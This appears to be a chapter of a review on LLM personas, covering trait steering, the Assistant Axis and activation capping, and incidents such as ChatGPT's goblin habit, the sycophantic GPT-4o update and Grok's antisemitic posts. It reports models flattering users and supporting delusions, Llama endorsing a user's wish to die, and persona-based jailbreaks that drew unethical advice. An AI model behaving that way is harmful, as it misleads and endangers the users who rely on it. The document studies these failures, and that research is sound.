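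The study's persona comparison does not include fine-tuning. The study tests fine-tuning only on AxBench, where a model has to work a given concept into its answer and receives a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance. LoRA scored 0.64 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.60 on Gemma-2-9B, below prompting (0.73 and 1.08) and the best steering method (0.87 and 1.12). These low scores are weak evidence about character training, because AxBench supplies 72 training examples per concept, while *Open Character Training* used about 14 million tokens per persona.

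### Emotions by prompt, vector and fine-tuning

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on the same scale in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They steered four models toward emotions such as anger and joy, and toward the Big Five traits. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each answer and rated its coherence from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 4.7 for coherence without steering.

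| Method | Answers with the intended emotion (%) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, instruction only | 77.5 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two layers, coefficient 3 | 50.3 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two layers, coefficient 5 | 74.5 | 3.9 |
| Vector at every layer, coefficient 0.8 | 92.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional sentences | 73.5 | 4.3 |

The text with the highest emotion score is barely coherent, so a trait score alone can't rank methods. Some rows have the same coherence score, though. At a coherence of 4.6, the plain prompt scores 27 points higher than the vector, and at 4.3, the prompt with examples scores 14 points higher than fine-tuning. Human annotators ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did.

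However, prompting was the hardest method to adjust. Asking for slight or intense emotion changed its strength only a little. Vectors gave finer control but increasingly reduced the quality of the text. Longer fine-tuning strengthened the emotion while the text stayed good.

The result for fine-tuning seems to conflict with *Open Character Training*, where the trained models usually beat the prompted ones. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while *Open Character Training* used thousands of full answers in character. They also tried training on preference pairs, as the first stage of character training does, but in their main comparison only two of the steering vectors produced weaker emotion than this method did. Fine-tuning methods and data vary too much for one ranking to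 settle how fine-tuning compares with prompting and steering.

In their personality tests, models fine-tuned to be extraverted scored well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but less well when they had to write answers. A model can evidently learn to describe itself as outgoing without sounding very outgoing, so multiple-choice scores alone can be misleading.

### Combining trait vectors

The strongest results for steering come from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They made a difference-in-means vector for each end of the Big Five traits, such as outgoing and solitary, and treated personality as arithmetic:

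v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors should give a character with both traits, and subtracting one vector should suppress that trait. In a test with the outgoing coefficient held at 1, raising the compassionate coefficient from −1 to 2 increased the agreeableness score from 85.3 to 98.4, but extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. The two traits hardly interfered with each other, at least at these strengths.

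On PersonalityBench, a set of questions about everyday situations, Llama-3-8B scored 9.60 out of 10 with activation steering and 9.61 with fine-tuning. It scored 8.39 with a single-adjective prompt and 9.43 with a fuller description. The steering used one vector at a time, so these scores aren't evidence about combinations of vectors.

The scores aren't evidence about coherence either. Each score adds two ratings from 1 to 5, one for each end of a trait, and the judge rates only how strongly the trait comes through, so a caricature could get full marks. Feng and colleagues checked their judges against three human experts on 200 answers and found close agreement, but the experts also rated only the trait. The best methods score so near the maximum that the benchmark has little room to separate them. The gap between the two prompts is also far larger than the gap between the better prompt and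 steering.

Another test applied the combined vectors to 800 situations from ongoing conversations. Before each reply, the model set a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each trait based on the situation. In one example, a food truck owner with a long queue is invited to join a trade group. The model lowered conscientiousness, and the reply sounded flustered, which fit the situation.

The judge preferred the steered answers in 73 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the model. But the baseline was the same model without steering or the extra step of working out which mood the situation called for. Putting that analysis into a prompt might have worked equally well, but the study didn't test this. The steered answers won only 48 to 61 percent of comparisons on depth and relevance of information. Qwen3-4B, which had the highest overall win rate, won 49 percent on this measure.

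### Accuracy under a new persona

*Open Character Training* tested the loving persona, the malicious persona and a third, called "flourishing", on five standard benchmarks. The flourishing persona is candid and puts the good of humanity first. Each cell in this table gives the score before training, followed by the scores for the flourishing, loving and malicious personas.

| Model | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
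|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 / 42.9 / 45.4 / 34.1 | 67.4 / 64.1 / 65.3 / 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 / 47.9 / 47.4 / 35.6 | 74.1 / 74.2 / 74.4 / 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 / 44.5 / 46.6 / 35.8 | 60.6 / 59.5 / 59.2 / 56.8 |

The researchers conclude that only the malicious persona lost much ability, and that the loss may be deliberate, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. Most of the table supports them. The exception is Qwen's TruthfulQA score, which also fell by about 7 points for both benign personas. Those drops are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard errors are only a little over 1 point.

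Too much warmth is also an unlikely explanation for the drop on TruthfulQA, because the flourishing persona tells people hard truths and its score fell as far as the loving persona's. The cause is more likely something the two training runs shared. Qwen also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning that neither persona would be expected to improve. Perhaps training changed how Qwen responds to the format of these tests, and this caused some of the TruthfulQA loss too.

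All five benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they could miss the errors that the Oxford researchers found in free-form replies. The researchers also didn't run the benchmarks on the prompted and steered models, so the results can't show which method reduces accuracy the least.

Feng and colleagues report that MMLU scores hardly changed under their combined vectors. But the model set its own steering coefficients, and for exam questions it set them near zero, so those answers were barely steered.

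Some side effects may come with the persona regardless of how a developer produces it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded more often when Llama was made to express joy, whether by a steering vector or a prompt. The Oxford warmth instructions also caused errors both in training and in a system prompt, so switching methods might make the text more coherent without making the model more reliable.

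## Measurements inside the model: how far it is from its default persona

Trait and coherence scores measure a persona by the text it produces. If the default persona has its own location in activation space, researchers can also use activations to calculate how far a model is from it at any point in a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that location in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

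### From 275 roles to a map of personas

The researchers listed 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. For comparison, the researchers collected default answers to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

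Models don't always play the role they are prompted to play, so an LLM judge sorted the answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the model ignored the role, then separated those in which it fully became the character from those in which it played along but still identified itself as an AI. They averaged the activations of each group at a middle layer, so one role could give two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

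The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main differences among these vectors. The first component is the direction along which the vectors differ most, and each later component is the direction along which they differ most among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Suppose each role's vector had only two numbers and, after subtracting the average, the ghost was at (−3, 1), the bard at (−3, −1), the reviewer at (3, 1) and the consultant at (3, −1). The roles differ mainly in the first number, so the first component points along it. The squared distances from the average add up to 36 along the first number and 4 along the second, so the first component accounts for 36/40, or 90 percent, of the variation.

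The real vectors have thousands of numbers, but a few components described most of the differences among them. Four components accounted for 70 percent of the variation in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the resulting map persona space.

The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

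The researchers then located the default persona on this map, using a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles on each component. The default persona was extreme on the first component, only 0.03 from the end, but fairly ordinary on the next nine, where it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

The researchers left the default persona out when they computed the components, so the calculation did not force it to an extreme. But they included vectors from partial role-play, in which the model still identified as an AI, and this may have helped make resemblance to the assistant the largest difference. A second map, built from 240 character traits instead of roles, avoided this complication and gave a similar result. Its first component ran from traits such as conscientious and calm to traits such as flippant and bitter.

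For the rest of the study, the researchers used a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis:

v = mean of the default answers − mean of the fully played roles

This is a difference in means, like the persona vectors used to steer single traits. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. But in the older Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, so Lu and colleagues recommend the difference in means for other models.

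### Steering away from the default

To test whether the axis affects behavior, the researchers steered the models along it while asking them about their identity. They chose 50 roles close to the default persona, such as researcher and lawyer, because an unsteered model usually plays these while still calling itself an AI. They combined each role with four system prompts and five questions, such as "Who are you?"

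As steering moved the models further from the default, they increasingly claimed to be someone else. Unsteered Qwen, prompted to be an economist, answered that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Prompted to be a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on non-human identities, while Llama took on human and non-human ones about equally often.

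With even stronger steering, the models often became mystical and theatrical, whatever role they had been given. Llama, in the role of a planner, described pausing to gaze into the cosmos and then named itself Ka'zion. Gemma, in the role of a statistician, wrote of "the bitter tang of a Type II error". Qwen kept inventing human lives for longer before it also shifted toward this style.

These answers caricature role-playing in general rather than any one role. The axis is the default minus the average of all the roles, so a strong push away from the default amplifies whatever the roles have in common. The few supernatural characters on the list, such as the ghosts and leviathans, probably didn't determine the axis's direction, so they probably aren't the source of the mystical tone. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed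 Qwen's axis from 30 random roles, of which only the alien, the angel and the genie aren't human. The new axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original.

Steering toward the default instead made the models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These jailbreaks worked on unsteered models 65 to 89 percent of the time. When steered toward the default, the models usually still engaged with the subject but gave harmless answers.

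### The axis before assistant training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis by running the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no assistant training, on the answers that the trained version had written in its various roles. The first components of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and their vectors for the same role had similarities above 0.99.

This suggests the base model already distinguishes a consultant's answers from a ghost's. But both versions processed the same text, so the test shows little about which characters the base model would produce on its own.

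Steering is a better test of that. The researchers took the axis from the trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions per opening at each steering strength.

Steering toward the assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendly and kind more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pre-training data, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. The decline in religious speakers fits the mystical style that appeared when the researchers steered trained models the other way.

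### Conversations that move a model away

The next experiment used no steering or system prompt. Three stronger models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played human users in conversations of up to 15 turns. There were 100 conversations for each pairing of models in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. At every turn, the researchers averaged the tested model's activations over its answer and calculated where that average fell along the axis.

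Coding and writing conversations kept the models near their default persona, with slight drift, except that Gemma moved away from it in some writing conversations, probably because users had asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models away from the default, whichever model played the user.

The kind of message had a similar effect within conversations. Models stayed close to the default after technical questions, requests for edits and well-defined tasks such as writing a checklist. They moved away when users disclosed painful feelings or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or describe its experience.

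The researchers then tried to predict a model's position from the user's latest message alone, by fitting a regression to embeddings of 15,000 messages. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a debugging question puts a model at 8 on the axis and a confession of loneliness puts it at 3, regardless of what came before. A confession then lowers the position by 5 if it follows a debugging question, but doesn't change it if it follows another confession. The latest message therefore predicts the position perfectly but the change poorly. If each message instead moved the model a set distance from its current position, the change would be easier to predict.

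These results suggest that a model's distance from its default persona depends mostly on the current message and doesn't build up over the conversation. A therapy-like conversation may keep a model far from its default because the user keeps sending emotional messages. However, the user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so the regression can't fully separate the effect of the current message from the effect of what came before. Part of the regression's predictive success may also come from distinguishing coding conversations from therapy-like ones.

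In one case, a model returned to its default persona without any intervention. Under a persona-based jailbreak, Qwen played a corrupt information broker, and its position on the axis dropped as it began giving unethical advice. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further. But when the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the position rose with each explanation until it was back in the default range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the reruns. This fits the finding that models lose an assigned character faster in task-focused conversations than in interviews.

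A model can be far from its default persona without being harmful. The researchers had Qwen play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the default, the more often it complied, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 across the models). Models near the default hardly ever gave harmful answers, while those far from it varied by role. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the model gave many more harmful answers when playing a demon.

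### Activation capping

If a model behaves worse when it leaves its default range, one remedy is to stop it from leaving. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which changes activations only when they fall below a set position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is a token's activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the token's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the position to τ.

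For an example with two numbers per token, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5.

| Token | h | Position h·v | h·v − τ | Amount added | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the default | (5, 5) | 7 | 2 | none | (5, 5) |
| Far from the default | (3, −1) | 1 | −4 | 4v = (2.4, 3.2) | (5.4, 2.2) |

The second token's new position along the axis is 0.6 × 5.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 5, the minimum. Its position at right angles to the axis, along (0.8, −0.6), stays at 3. Capping therefore changes only how assistant-like the activations are.

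The name is slightly confusing, since this "cap" is a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one. It applies both limits to a model's written reasoning to discourage it from exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Thresholds that altered more of the reasoning had a stronger effect.

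Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded for default and role-played answers, which gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the average default answer is near this value. That is puzzling, because the default should be close to the top of the range, unless they count percentiles from the assistant end. If the average default answer is near τ, capping will also make small changes to many tokens in ordinary answers.

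Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. At the best settings, harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic's summary for general readers gives roughly 50 percent. Scores on four benchmarks (IFEval, GSM8K, a harder version of MMLU and a test of emotional intelligence) didn't fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

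This is a much better trade-off than strong steering usually offers, but two things may make it look better than it is. The researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report results, whereas Raj tested the chosen coefficients on new questions. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks that keep a model near its default, where capping has little effect. None of them tests fiction or role-play, where capping would intervene most, so they don't show whether a capped model can still play a convincing villain in a game. Capped Qwen would still play the information broker, but it suggested legal alternatives.

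The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen originally called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, Llama had supported a distressed user's wish to die, but the capped version recognised the danger and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so a calmer user can't explain the improvement.

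### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues measured the axis only in English. Yoo and colleagues translated the roles and questions and computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Random variation can't account for most of the difference, since two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other.

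Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621. It also had the largest gap between the default and the roles, perhaps because Qwen's Chinese developer trained the model differently in that language.

In all 30 other languages, the average default answer was below the threshold set for English, so capping at that threshold would alter ordinary answers. The changes would be largest in languages with little web text.

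The effect on steering was smaller. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen away from its default in nine languages while giving it a persona-based jailbreak. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points. The English axis therefore still works fairly well in other languages, even when their own axes point in quite different directions. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and Qwen played roles less fully in languages with little web text, so some of the variation may reflect weaker language skills rather than a different default persona.

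### What assigned personas keep from the assistant

An axis reduces a persona to one number. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, instead used sparse autoencoders to look for the separate features that make up the assistant and its personas. They studied a small model, Gemma 3 4B, while it answered emotional messages as itself, answered them as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or wrote a story.

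The researchers kept features that appeared often and differed between the situations, then strengthened and suppressed each one to see how the text changed. Of the 529 features that remained at three layers, 15 brought out some aspect of the assistant. Some produced habits such as comforting the user or offering help, and others made characters describe themselves as AIs. Random changes of similar size never had these effects.

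The habit features were active in 82 percent of default answers on average and in 57 percent of answers in character, but in hardly any stories. One of these features, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 percent of answers from every character, including the dog. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds a character to it, while a person in a story lacks that core. They found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

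Part of this "core" may come from having a conversation. Both the assistant and Poppy are replying to someone who is upset, while there is nobody to comfort when the model writes a story. But that can't easily explain the features for being an AI, one of which was active in 47 to 99 percent of the answers, depending on the character. If the assistant persona is still partly active behind an assigned character, it should return more easily in a long conversation.

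The study also found features that separate a detached assistant from a fully immersed character. Danilov and colleagues call the immersed state Immersive Simulation Mode. One such feature was active in 4 percent of default answers, 45 percent of Jane's and nearly all of the other characters' answers. Strengthening it made the writing more literary, while suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant explaining how it would play the part. Other features that made text more literary also moved the activations away from the assistant, which may help explain why the far end of the Assistant Axis is so theatrical.

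Immersion sometimes began without the model being given a role. The feature was active in 23 percent of default answers to users expressing stress and 16 percent of those to angry users, and some of these answers included stage directions. In 12 ten-turn conversations with an emotional simulated user, Gemma was immersed from the first turn, partly because the researchers had chosen opening messages that already had this effect on it. Llama started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. In 12 neutral conversations, both models stayed near zero.

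### How loose the tether is

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default persona. Their conversations support this in that an emotional or philosophical message was enough to move a model away from that persona. But returning to it was also easy in the same experiments, where a few practical questions brought Qwen back from an assigned criminal role.

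It is less certain whether a model carries drift forward from earlier messages. Llama's gradual immersion suggests that it can, and so do the long programming sessions that Ding and colleagues studied. After one session with over 1,200 user turns, 17 of 23 models answered the same message in a noticeably less assistant-like way than they did after filler text, so the earlier conversation must have made the difference. That count depends on one LLM judge. The result also limits the claim that coding keeps models near their default, which rests on simulated conversations of at most 15 turns. A short inserted exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, so the drift wasn't hard to reverse.

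The simulated users may have made the model seem to drift from its default persona more easily than it really does. They were told to evoke "interesting persona behavior", which most people who use an assistant aren't trying to do. Using three different models as users and having people read the transcripts guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against the effect of instructions that all three shared.

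A change in position may also partly reflect the subject of the conversation. When the researchers computed the axis, every role answered the same questions, so differences in subject largely cancelled out. The conversation experiment covered different subjects, so text about grief might lie further along the axis than text about code even if the same character wrote both. The replayed conversations are better evidence that the axis tracks something about the persona, because capping it changed how the models treated the user.

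Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that one straight line can represent the whole default persona, since some of it may be nonlinear or stored in the weights without appearing in the activations. Costa and Vicente compared 1,000 prompted personas in versions of Qwen3 with and without training on insecure code, and found that the balance among personas can change in more complex ways than a shift in one direction. A model could therefore stay at the same point on the axis while its persona changed in some other respect.

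The largest gap is in the choice of models. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier or reasoning models, and they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Yoo and colleagues used the same three models, and Danilov and colleagues used smaller ones. Written reasoning might keep a model closer to its default persona, since working through a problem resembles the bounded tasks that kept these models near theirs. Or it might give an unusual persona more text to build on. Measuring models' positions on the axis in the same emotional conversations, with reasoning mode on and off, would help decide between these possibilities.

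## Personality changes in deployed systems

A deployed assistant's persona can change without anyone planning it, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the persona and decide in advance what to measure. Outsiders usually learn the cause of such a change only if the developer publishes it. These incidents show that the effects seen in experiments also reach ordinary users on a large scale. But they can't be used to estimate how often personas change, because developers rarely publish rates and the only known cases are those somebody noticed.

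### The goblin habit in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its metaphors and asked colleagues to check for those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent.

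OpenAI doesn't give the rate before the launch, so these figures don't show how common the habit was. For example, if one answer in 100,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than three in 100,000 did afterwards. The company saw little reason for alarm at that point.

Goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent per answer under Nerdy as elsewhere:

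(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt could explain some of this, but the mentions also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. Developers train personalities partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of OpenAI's reward signals was meant to encourage the Nerdy style.

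OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words. If the scores were unrelated to the words, the figure should have been around half. The words themselves may not have raised the scores, since answers that mention goblins are probably playful in other ways too. But training reinforces whatever high-scoring answers contain, so the model would have learned to use the words more often in either case.

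The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without it. OpenAI tracked the rates with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if 78 in 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers mention goblins, and both rates triple, they become 234 and 3 in 10,000.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behavior. Another part of training that favored creatures under every prompt could also have produced the parallel rise. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Still, that reward stood out clearly in the audit, so transfer is the more likely explanation.

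A feedback loop probably made the habit worse. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. If those examples mention goblins, the model becomes more likely to write about goblins, and its answers supply more such examples. This loop doesn't depend on the Nerdy prompt. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

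OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it bans mentioning the whole list of creatures, and any other animal, unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the ban. The instruction only suppresses the habit, which was much easier than removing it from the weights.

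This small fault is closer to caricature than to a loss of ability, but it bears on whether training can change a default persona. OpenAI was training a role that users could switch on and off, and part of that role became a habit of the default persona. Dubiński and colleagues' retrained models had almost the reverse problem, in that they behaved badly mainly under certain prompts. Neither result suggests that developers can count on training to affect only the intended situations.

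The goblins were also unusually easy to trace because a program can count a rare word. If a model became slightly quicker to agree with its users, there would be no such word to count.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In the terms used for steered models, the update left GPT-4o fluent but made it less reliable.

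The change came from training. OpenAI had combined several adjustments that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Harmless changes can add up, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. Three new signals each give the honest answer 5 points and the flattering one 9, but each signal's points count for only a fifth of their value.

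| Rewards in use | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Main reward and one new signal | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Main reward and all three | 11.0 | 11.4 |

If developers test the signals one at a time, the honest answer scores higher each time, but with all three in place, training starts to favour flattery. The real adjustments also involved memory and fresher data, and OpenAI describes its account of how they combined as an early assessment.

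OpenAI's tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The Oxford warmth experiments had also shown that standard exams can miss a similar problem.

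Many users quickly noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

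OpenAI could easily reverse this change because it still had the old weights. OpenAI says the emergency system prompt reduced much of the harm, but it gives no measurements, so it is less clear how much the prompt helped.

The incident shows how many people one change of persona can reach. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The number who received a harmful answer is unknown. OpenAI also blames too much attention to short-term feedback, which may be why the trial users' approval was misleading, since someone can enjoy a flattering answer at first and regret following it a month later.

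### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model had accidentally restored old instructions the night before the posts.

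To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and identified three passages. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect a post's tone and context in its reply. The third told it to "reply to the post just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech.

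None of the three passages mentions Nazis or Jews. An instruction to match the tone of a conversation lets the people writing in it set part of the persona, so its effect depends on the thread. The same instruction could produce friendly banter under a post about gardening. In Li and colleagues' paired conversations, LLaMA2 had mirrored its partner to a milder degree without being instructed to.

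xAI's statement, quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), calls the cause independent of the language model behind Grok. That may be true of what changed that night. But how a model responds to an instruction depends on its training, and another model might have answered the same lines with nothing worse than rude jokes. Engadget also notes that Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, and that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting. Mirroring alone doesn't easily explain those replies. Without xAI's logs and the exact model, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

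xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and thanked users on X for helping to identify the problem. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. It then deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and promised to publish the new system prompt. A persona that comes from instructions should be the easiest kind to reverse, but developers first have to know which text the model is receiving. Fraile Navarro's agent "Paul" had a similar problem, except that the software had dropped an instruction instead of adding one.

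### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic ran a deliberate public trial of activation steering in 2024. It had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier model, that became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. The company turned the feature up and let anyone talk to the modified model for 24 hours.

In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model is asked how to spend $10 and recommends driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story is about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and when asked to imagine its own appearance, it describes the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison, in his own *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". He also copied out steps from the model's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, in which the cook melts the chocolate with seawater and pours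 it over the bridge.

The sentences are readable, but the bridge has displaced the question, much as an exaggerated persona displaces the topic in CoMPosT. The pelican's name is still usable but the recipe isn't, so the same steering did more damage to a task with several dependent steps. These examples are hand-picked, though, and don't show how often the model failed.

Anthropic measured the effects of this kind of steering more carefully a few months later in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). It tested 29 other features of the same model, all related to social bias or political views, at steering factors from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for every feature. Beyond that range it dropped sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable.

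This differs from the steady MMLU scores that Izawa and colleagues reported, perhaps because Anthropic steered the whole input as well as the answer. Steering the exam question may have caused the model to misread it.

Some of the 29 features also had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's age-bias score by 13 percent. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature that was supposed to be about immigration. These effects occurred within the steering range that left MMLU scores mostly intact, so a developer could preserve the model's ability and still change its opinions unintentionally.

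Golden Gate Claude was the easiest of the four cases to diagnose and reverse. Anthropic knew what it had changed, had warned users not to expect reasonable answers, and could stop amplifying the feature to restore the ordinary model.

### Persona tests on current frontier models

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let personality problems block a launch. Some developers now publish measurements of character alongside their safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, covers one model sold with two levels of safeguards. Another AI model tested it in about 4,100 sessions by playing the user and setting up situations, and a judge model scored each session on several dozen qualities.

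Three of these qualities concern how stable a persona is. "Character drift" is the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. "Behavior consistency" is how similarly the model behaves across repeated runs of the same or similar scenarios, and a third score compares how the model describes itself with what it does. Anthropic describes the model's character as generally similar to earlier versions, but the model scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth and humour and was more often dismissive or moralizing. A default persona can evidently change between versions even when its developer is measuring it.

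The drift score is an imperfect measure of drift. Anthropic acknowledges that the audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, where drift should matter most. The judge also scores every session on nearly every quality, even irrelevant ones, so Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

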